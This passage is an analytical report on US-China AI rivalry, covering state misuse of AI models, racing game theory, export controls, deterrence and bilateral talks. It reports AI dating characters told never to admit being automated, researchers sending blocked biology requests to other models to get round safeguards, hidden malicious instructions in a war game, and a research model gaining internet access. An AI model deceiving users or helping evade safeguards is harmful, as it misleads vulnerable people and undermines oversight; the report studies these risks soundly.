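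The groups are easy to confuse because Microsoft gives every Chinese state group a name ending in "Typhoon". The two that Microsoft and OpenAI caught using ChatGPT's underlying models in 2024 were Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon. Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon may well use AI by now, since so many other hackers do, but their past success shows that China could threaten American citizens without AI.

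An Iranian attack in April 2026 comes closer to an AI-assisted attack on a service that ordinary Americans use. A group calling itself Ababil of Minab attacked Vyncs, an American company that lets customers track their vehicles by GPS, and reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script that listed and deleted the company's databases. Recorded Future thinks the group is probably tied to Iran's intelligence ministry, but does not describe how the attack affected Vyncs's customers. ChatGPT's contribution also seems small, because deleting a database takes little skill once a hacker has access to it.

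### Influence operations

Russian and Iranian organisations have certainly used AI to produce propaganda. It is much less certain that the propaganda changed anyone's mind.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking Claude user ran a daily news operation through a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. Its scripts praised Russia and attacked France while appearing to come from local journalists. Anthropic calls this a covert operation directed by the Russian state. The user also had Claude score the station's staff on their articles and recommend whom to fire. Claude refused to label real people as militants, a label that could have led security forces to act against them.

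The station gave this operation an audience that most others lack. Anthropic rates reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, where one means the content stayed within a single community on one platform. The radio operation scored four, and the three Iranian propaganda institutions that used Claude scored three. In another Russian case, a former editor of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to prepare articles for Russian state media and spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the 2025 election. One matching Telegram post had about 2,000 views.

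In October 2026, OpenAI reported on foreign operations that also took effort but had modest results. Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, apparently with local staff who did not know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of the claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

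The largest audiences came during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. One analysis cited by Recorded Future found that Iranian diplomatic accounts, which posted AI-made memes mocking American leaders, drew nearly a billion views in 50 days. Another found 47 fake accounts that drew more than 40 million views with AI-made scenes of American military funerals, distressed soldiers and grieving families. These scenes may have frightened real families, but view counts can include people who watched for only a second, and they don't measure whether viewers believed what they saw.

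Experiments suggest that AI can persuade people under the right conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised almost three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Those results come from direct attempts to persuade, whereas most of the propaganda OpenAI and Anthropic describe is posts and articles that people can ignore.

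Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to secret manipulation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Their 3,160 participants used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy when the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

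This is fairly reassuring about a foreign chatbot with a hidden political slant, although a one-point shift could still decide a close vote if it held across millions of users. It is less reassuring about personal contact. The operator in Syria used Claude for live conversations with selected people, and experiments on the general public don't measure how well that works on someone who is lonely, poor or worried about relatives.

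Influence operations also fit the fourth step badly. A defamed politician is an identifiable victim, but a voter who reads a false article usually is not, and it is hard to tell whose vote the article changed.

### Fake dating profiles and stolen identities

Fraud has clearer victims. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps aimed at American users and filled them with characters run by Anthropic's Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The characters sent about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per person.

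The apps advertised their profiles as human, but about three in four were AI. The rest belonged to paid workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to make the service seem genuine. Users had a limited number of messages and had to buy more. The studio told Claude never to admit it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video. When some users disclosed serious illness or distress, Claude stayed in character.

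This case meets the first four steps, though Anthropic does not estimate how much money people lost. The operation was based in China, but that does not necessarily mean the Chinese government ran it, and Anthropic reports no government involvement.

North Korea's remote workers are a better example of fraud by a state. Prosecutors counted 68 Americans whose identities were stolen in the scheme involving Christina Chapman, who kept laptops for the workers in Arizona. The case nearly meets all five steps for American citizens, but nobody has publicly tied the AI-altered documents that Microsoft found to those 68 victims.

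### Did Iran use Chinese AI weapons against Americans?

The most alarming claim of physical harm came in April 2026, when Mahmood told Congress that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons powered by Chinese AI. In a paper published the same day, Mahmood added that the Chinese AI was "made with stolen U.S. technology". A month later, the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) repeated the sentence from the testimony as an example of the dangers of Chinese theft.

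Mahmood's only source in both documents is a Washington Post article of 4 April, which also appeared as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* (2026). The article describes Chinese companies that use AI to analyse satellite images, flight trackers and shipping data, and publish or sell what they learn about American forces. It does not describe an AI-powered weapon. One of the companies, MizarVision, posted the numbers and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar before the war.

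The article does not establish that Iran used this material either. MizarVision does not publish its customer list. American officials and intelligence experts disagreed about whether the companies' products were a real threat and whether adversaries were making credible use of them. They also doubted some of the companies' boasts, such as having recorded communications between two stealth bombers. The article also does not say that the companies built their AI with stolen American technology.

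On 5 April, ABC News reported, citing American defence intelligence, that Iran was using MizarVision's images to choose targets, according to Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases*. The company's software labels the equipment and buildings in an image, so an analyst can identify them in minutes instead of hours.

Most of the later reporting is about satellites and images. *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026) reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had bought a satellite from a Chinese company and used it to target American forces, possibly including a base in Saudi Arabia that Iran struck on 14 March. The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satelite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Iran obtained images from Chinese sources before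 a strike that killed three American servicemen. In September, CNN reported that images and intelligence from "Chinese groups" had helped Iran improve its targeting dramatically, according to Political Wire's *Chinese Intelligence Aiding Iran’s Targeting of U.S. Sites* (2026).

Chinese help with Iranian targeting has been credibly reported, and AI may have sped up some of it. No public evidence links an image labelled by AI to a particular death. Recorded Future reviewed the first half of 2026 and concluded that nobody had independently confirmed Iran's use of AI on the battlefield.

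Iran is responsible for its own strikes. Beijing's responsibility is harder to judge because the companies are formally private, although some have links to the Chinese military. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute told the Post that the state can benefit from such companies while denying responsibility for what they do, even when it directs them. The reported victims were soldiers in a war, but politicians who speak of harm to citizens usually mean civilians at home.

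### Weapons still in development

Anthropic has also caught people using Claude to design weapons. A group in northern Yemen used it to write guidance software for a rocket, then, within hours of an apparently failed test, used it again to work out what had gone wrong. Freelancers in Russia tried to build a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without human approval. They tested the software in simulation and loaded parts of it onto real circuit boards.

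A researcher in China with links to military institutes built software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. An Iran-linked user compiled handbooks for tracking American warships, with a list of personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs. Both were attempts to build tools or prepare for an attack, and Anthropic does not report that anyone was hurt in either case.

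State involvement varies too. Anthropic judges that the Russian drone builders were not a state entity, although they claimed to have government funding. It does not attribute the Yemeni group to the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen.

### Biological research

Biological weapons could do far more damage than any of these projects, but there is very little evidence that a state has used AI to make one. Anthropic published five cases in September but withheld the countries, institutions and some technical details. It does not claim that the scientists involved meant any harm.

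The most worrying case concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or months. Researchers wanted Claude's help with a grant application for work to make the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The work was to take place at a military research institute. Claude's safeguards blocked the requests, so the platform they used began sending such questions to other companies' models. Claude later helped edit some of the results.

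In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on stronger models limited the researcher to two of Claude's weakest versions, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help. The other three cases involved relatives of the smallpox virus, animal venoms and redesigned toxins.

Intentions are hard to infer because the same experiments can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. The institution running the experiments is a clue, but armies also study diseases to protect their soldiers. The scientists may not know the purpose of their work either. In the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

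Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Its cases show that scientists connected with such states have evaded the rules to use American models, but Anthropic says the cases do not show that an AI-assisted biological attack is imminent.

### The cases on the five steps

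Every case below involves at least some ability to cause harm and an attempt to do so, except the biological research, where nobody has shown an attempt to make a weapon.

| Case | Completed act | Harm to identifiable people | State responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese surveillance of critics and minorities | Yes | Lost privacy; later consequences unknown | Probable, partly through contractors |
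| Iranian domestic surveillance | Yes | Lost privacy; a likely role in violent repression | High confidence |
| South Korean bank breaches | Yes | About 100,000 records exposed | None shown |
| Attack on Vyncs | Reported | Not described | Probably Iranian intelligence |
| Russian and Iranian propaganda | Yes | A few defamed people; effect on others unknown | Well supported in several cases |
| Dating apps | Yes | At least 25,000 people in contact with AI characters | None shown |
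| North Korean remote workers | Yes | Stolen identities, not tied to AI in each case | Court cases support it |
| Chinese images labelled by AI in the Iran war | Reported | Deaths in strikes, not tied to AI | Iran for the strikes; China's role unclear |
| Biological research | No weapon known | None reported | Some state-supported research; no hostile purpose shown |

### What "may" asserts

Much of the political argument is about possible future harm rather than past cases. In July 2026, members of two House committees took part in a war game that simulated a series of AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), the scenarios included stolen passwords, interference with logistics, a misinformation campaign and malicious instructions hidden from an AI system's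 owner. One participant, Texas Republican Michael McCaul, spoke of the destruction Anthropic's Mythos model could cause in the wrong hands.

An exercise like this can reveal gaps in a plan, but it is not evidence that an attack is likely. "China may use AI to harm Americans" means only that the harm is possible. China's ability to cause it, the first step, is almost enough to make the statement true, and no number of years without an attack could disprove it. It is true whether the chance is one in three or one in a million. To be useful for a budget, the claim needs a probability, a time period and an estimate of the damage.

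The lack of past cases is weak evidence about the risk of rare events. If the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack were 1 percent a year, three years would pass without one about 97 percent of the time. If the chance were 50 percent a year, this would happen only 12.5 percent of the time. The record so far is therefore a good reason to reject claims that disaster is almost certain every year, but it gives little reason to dismiss a risk of 1 percent. Models are also improving, so even a long period without an attack would mainly be evidence about weaker models.

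A small risk can justify spending if the damage would be great enough. Economists compare the cost of a protective measure with the damage it can be expected to prevent:

spending is worthwhile if cost < reduction in probability × damage

CAISI's requested budget for 2027 is $28 million. If a successful attack would cost $100 billion, a figure chosen for illustration, the budget would pay for itself by cutting the chance of such an attack that year by 0.028 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.972 percent. Governments already reason this way about other dangers. The United States stores enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population, although the world's last known case was in 1978.

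Anthropic used similar reasoning when it put stronger biological safeguards on its recent models. It did not wait for somebody to build a weapon, but acted once its tests could no longer rule out that the models would help with dangerous research. Such safeguards also hinder scientists working on vaccines.

The argument's main weakness is that nobody knows the numbers. A speaker can make almost any programme look worthwhile by imagining a large enough disaster, and agencies that deal with pandemics, earthquakes or nuclear accidents can do the same. These programmes all compete for the same money, so a possible catastrophe is a reason to compare them rather than fund the one with the most frightening story.

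The estimate of how much a programme would reduce the probability of an attack is usually the hardest number to defend. A better testing centre might help stop someone from using an American model to design a virus, but it would do little to protect a bank that has not installed security updates, or a Uyghur whose relatives are within reach of the Chinese police. Even when an attack would be terrible, a programme prevents damage only if it makes the attack less likely or less harmful.

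## Does the rivalry make AI systems more or less secure?

Rivalry gives a leading AI developer a good reason to protect its models from theft, but also a reason to spend less time checking how those models behave. The argument that racing makes developers careless is older than today's chatbots, and researchers have turned it into several mathematical models.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the best-known of these models. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability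 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both take every precaution, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. But either team could do better by cutting its safety from 1 to 0.82. Its chance of winning would rise to 66 percent and its expected payoff to 0.54, while the careful team's expected payoff would fall to 0.34. The careful team then has a reason to reduce its safety too.

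The cutting does stop eventually. Reducing safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by 0.01/µ, and each extra win is worth s × e. It also adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are one in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance when:

s × e / µ = 1 / n, so s = µ / (e × n)

With two teams, s is 0.5. The chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team expects a payoff of 0.25, half what each would get if both were fully cautious. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

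The risk also depends on enmity and on what the teams know. For two teams with µ = 1, the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity always reduces the risk. One way to reduce enmity is a windfall clause, a promise by the winner to share its profits. Under the payoff formula in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), halving enmity triples each team's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.75 when no team knows its own or any other team's capability.

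Knowledge is more surprising. Total ignorance is safest, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, ∆:

s = ∆ / e

At full enmity, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can maintain a safety level of up to 0.4. If it were more careful, the team behind would have reason to cut corners and overtake it.

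These percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the assumptions that the teams choose once and cannot negotiate, that no government can impose rules, and that precautions never make the product better. The last assumption may be wrong, since customers might prefer a model that does what they ask.

### What later models change

Whether a country benefits from racing depends partly on how much the winner gains. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a game between a front-runner and a laggard, each of which can race or join a moratorium. The winner gets 1 and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. Racing has an 85 percent chance of ending safely. If the countries are equally matched and both pause, each can expect 1 − W/2. A country that breaks the pause can expect at most 0.85, even if it is certain to win. Pausing is therefore in both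 countries' own interest whenever W is below 0.3. If the winner takes everything, a country can do better by breaking the pause.

The danger itself can also discourage racing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose their speed. When the danger is low, they race. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and going slowly are both stable outcomes, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Faster progress in safety favours going slowly but never rules out racing entirely.

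Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure the effect of competition by modeling three companies during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, danger rises with the AI's ability and the speed of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. Going slowly helps because a year of ordinary safety research cuts all later danger to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

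In Gan's model, companies that race finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. Requiring every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, would lower the chance only to 54 percent if they kept racing. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the results show how the incentives work rather than how likely a catastrophe is.

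Gan also separates two causes of excessive speed. Each company ignores the danger it creates for the others, and each wants to beat the others to a commercial prize. In Gan's main estimates, the race for that prize accounts for 44 percent to more than 90 percent of the extra risk. A company that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for all companies would, because its rivals slow down only part of the way.

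None of these models closely resembles the contest between the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies its theory to the two countries but assumes two identical players, and it notes that private companies and smaller states may also matter. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that ignore safety move faster but bear the risk themselves. Spreading the harm to others did not change the results, however.

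### Why a leader guards its secrets

Unlike caution, security against theft gives much of its benefit to the company that pays for it. Suppose a leader in the Armstrong model has a lead of 0.4 at full enmity, and a theft halves that lead. The leader still wins the race, but its safety level falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and so does the chance that its AI works. It would give up as much as half of its expected payoff to prevent the theft. In this example, security also makes the leader more careful, because a larger lead gives it less reason to rush.

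A company that tests a model for dangerous behaviour loses weeks of sales, while its competitors and the public get much of the benefit. A more intense race makes each lost week more expensive.

In Gan's model, however, secrecy keeps companies racing because it lets one of them get ahead. If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could gain a lead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. But Gan notes that real releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them too. Theft would not slow the leader in the same way, because thieves don't disclose what they have taken and the companies wouldn't all know they were level.

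The incentive to guard secrets is also limited. A company wants to stop competitors from copying its model, but it has less reason to stop a terrorist from misusing it. And the strongest protections slow down researchers, so a company in a hurry will skimp on them as well as on caution.

### What the companies did in 2025 and 2026

The companies' behaviour mostly fits this prediction. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted which employees could see sensitive projects, added fingerprint scanners and blocked unapproved connections to the internet. OpenAI sped up this work after DeepSeek released R1, which OpenAI suspected of copying its models. Anthropic announced its own protections for model weights in May 2025, and both companies have worked hard to stop distillation.

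OpenAI and Anthropic have both weakened commitments to be cautious. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI was giving some safety testers days instead of months, although OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made little sense for one company to make such a commitment while competitors pressed ahead.

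But AI companies can still act cautiously despite the rivalry. OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026, according to Axios. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access. The pauses were costly, but together they lasted less than four weeks, while the common rule in Gan's model would add 51 months.

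Anthropic's decision to restrict access to Mythos Preview is harder to interpret. It gave defenders time to fix software and cost Anthropic sales, but it also protected the model from distillation, so a company that cared only about its lead might have done something similar.

The companies' main joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is President Trump's preferred term for AI.) Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the voluntary accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. The audits could make each model safer, but every signatory still has as much to gain from finishing first as it did before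 the accord.

Competition with China is only part of the pressure on these companies. In October's test results, Anthropic and OpenAI were much closer to each other than to any Chinese developer. A developer that delays a release by a month is more likely to lose customers to another American company than to a Chinese one.

### Keeping a lead with export controls

The strategy closest to current American policy is to slow China by limiting its access to advanced chips. Supporters hope the leader will use the extra time to be careful, as in the formula s = ∆ / e.

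Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. He said China was probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, and that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The low orders could mean that export controls matter less to Chinese companies than expected, or that the Chinese government is accepting slower progress now to build its own chip industry.

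Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions will only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. This may be true over ten years, but the controls could still be useful over two, and China wanted its own chip industry before the controls began.

A more serious objection is that nothing makes the leader use its extra time for safety. Several American companies are racing one another, so a national lead of eight months doesn't give any of them eight months to spare. Using the lead for safety would require a domestic rule that slowed them all down, which is a separate policy from export controls. The lead is also far too short to allow a delay like the one in Gan's model.

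### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes deterrence instead. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data. The three argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could give the rival lasting dominance. A threatened power would spy on the project, then disrupt the training run with a cyberattack, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. If every government knows this, none has much to gain from racing to build superintelligence. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

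This idea is attractive partly because it requires no trust. Large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage, and states already hack one another. The proposal also includes steps to keep the threat under control, such as agreeing on what kinds of project would provoke sabotage and building data centres away from cities.

The comparison with nuclear weapons has several weaknesses. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but one training run looks much like another from outside, so a government would have to guess when a project had become intolerable. It could start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it guessed too early, or wait until sabotage could no longer stop the project. An attack on the project would usually only delay it, because the engineers would still know how to build the model. There may also be no single target to attack as AI research comes to depend more on better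 methods and less on one enormous training run.

The United States has a particular reason to hesitate over a policy meant to stop China from winning the AI race, because the policy would give China a justification for attacking American infrastructure. American companies are ahead, so their data centres would be the most likely targets.

### Agreeing on limits and checking them

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines the third main proposal, a pause by both countries. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to scrutiny.

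An agreement like this can hold without goodwill, as long as each country would discover a secret project in time to respond. That gets harder if the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's separate racing model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles the pace of research every year. At those rates, a secret project that would take 12 months to gain a decisive lead if it began at the start of a pause would take about six months if it began a year later, and three if it began two years later. If inspectors and the rival government together need five months to detect the project and respond, the pause becomes unsafe during its second year.

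*Agreements Have a Clock* finds that an agreement ends sooner when the countries are closer in ability, and that cheaper monitoring and a faster response can extend it. A country that wants a durable agreement therefore has to invest in inspection before inspection is needed. American companies could also cheat, though the usual objection is that China would. The companies' incentive to cheat would be greatest when AI was most valuable.

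Limits on AI are also harder to verify than limits on nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count chips in a known building, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers. As methods improve, a secret project needs fewer chips, so a limit that works one year may be too loose the next.

### How a theft undermines each strategy

Export controls are much less effective if China can copy an American model's weights and skip the expensive training. China would still need chips to run the model widely, but if the model could automate AI research, a limited number of chips might be enough to build the next model.

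Poor security can undermine deterrence, because a government could destroy the data centre where a model was trained and then find a copy running somewhere else. It also makes accidents more likely, because a company that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether he came to copy the model, damage it or prepare a later attack. But very strong security is also a problem for MAIM, because a state that can neither observe nor reach its rival's project cannot deter it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want better protection against terrorists and criminals, but the defences that stop a leading state's spies would also stop its saboteurs.

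Unlike deterrence, an agreement to pause AI development under inspection becomes easier to keep when both sides have excellent security. Such a pause depends on limiting training, but a country that steals weights gets a model without training it, and stolen research methods help a secret project get by with fewer chips. Inspection also requires foreigners to enter the most sensitive data centres, so both governments would have to find ways to verify a training run without revealing the model.

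### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and issued no joint statement. That November in Lima, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle was useful, but neither side agreed to inspections, and neither had announced plans to let AI make that decision.

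The US and Chinese governments appear to have held no formal dialogue on AI in 2025, though Trump and Xi met in Busan that October. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* records that the two leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, in which specialists assessed the visit, found "uncertain promise" in the new channels.

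In September, Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he kept chip controls out of the discussion. Trump and Xi accepted the idea at the White House four days later. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which announces a dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Beijing's version is almost identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI", as *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows.

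Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would lead the governments to use the channel or what each side would disclose. A model that escapes onto the internet would be an obvious case. An AI-assisted break-in by one government's own hackers would be another, but that government would have strong reasons not to disclose it.

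Bessent added in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement appears much broader than the 2024 understanding, but he described it both as covering "any military decisions" and as covering only major operations. The difference matters because automated systems already make small decisions, such as when to fire at an incoming missile.

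*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), the account by China's state news agency Xinhua, doesn't mention a military agreement. It says Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump suggested cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. Outsiders cannot tell exactly what the two governments agreed until both publish the same text.

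### Chinese rules and a British proposal

China has asked for international rules more often than the Trump administration has. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wants to base in Shanghai. A year later, according to Asia Times, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly from the Global South. These proposals serve China's interests, because an organisation in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over standards. They could still be useful, as can American proposals that help American companies.

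Chinese law also restricts developers at home. Companies must register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, and since September 2025 they have had to label AI-generated content. Much of this regulation concerns what chatbots may say about politics, which has little to do with theft or loss of control. But a government framework published in September 2025 lists loss of human control among AI's risks, so Chinese officials are at least discussing a danger that worries many American researchers.

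Trump has been less willing than Xi to accept limits on AI. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards in September while Trump resisted curbs. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

This is an obstacle for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. In 2027 Britain will chair the G20, which includes the United States and China. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham wants its members to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A voluntary compact might appeal to both governments, but it would leave their companies free to race.

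### Do talks help, or does one side exploit them?

Talks can help even if the two governments remain rivals, because neither wants an AI accident to be mistaken for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and remained rivals. Analysts told CBS News, in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, that the September summit produced no breakthrough but created working groups that could stop disputes from escalating.

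The racing models offer another reason to talk. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms facing an intermediate hazard may race or go slowly depending on what each expects the other to do. If the same is true of governments, credible information about China's plans could prevent a race that neither country wants. Conversely, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that talk of a race could push China into one even if it is not racing now.

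Sceptics fear that China would use talks to learn about American models, win relief from chip controls, or delay new controls while its companies catch up. A developer's testing methods can reveal what its models can do and which weaknesses it has found. Beijing could also sign an agreement that Chinese companies quietly ignore while American companies comply. According to Asia Times, some Chinese commentators were similarly suspicious before the September summit, telling readers that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its advantage.

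China's past use of hotlines supports some of this scepticism, because an alert system is of little use if one side stops answering whenever relations are bad. Beijing suspended several military channels in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

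So far, though, the United States has given up very little in the talks. Bessent excluded export controls from the negotiations in September, and the Commerce Department tightened them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts saw the new curbs as a test of the truce. The evidence does not yet show that China has exploited the talks to weaken the controls, or that either government has slowed down because of them.

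The risk depends on what the two sides share. An agreement to report escaped models would reveal little that a spy could use, but a detailed account of how a developer protects its weights would greatly help a thief. Negotiators can start with incident reporting and keep those security details secret. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could specify which incidents each country must report and how quickly.
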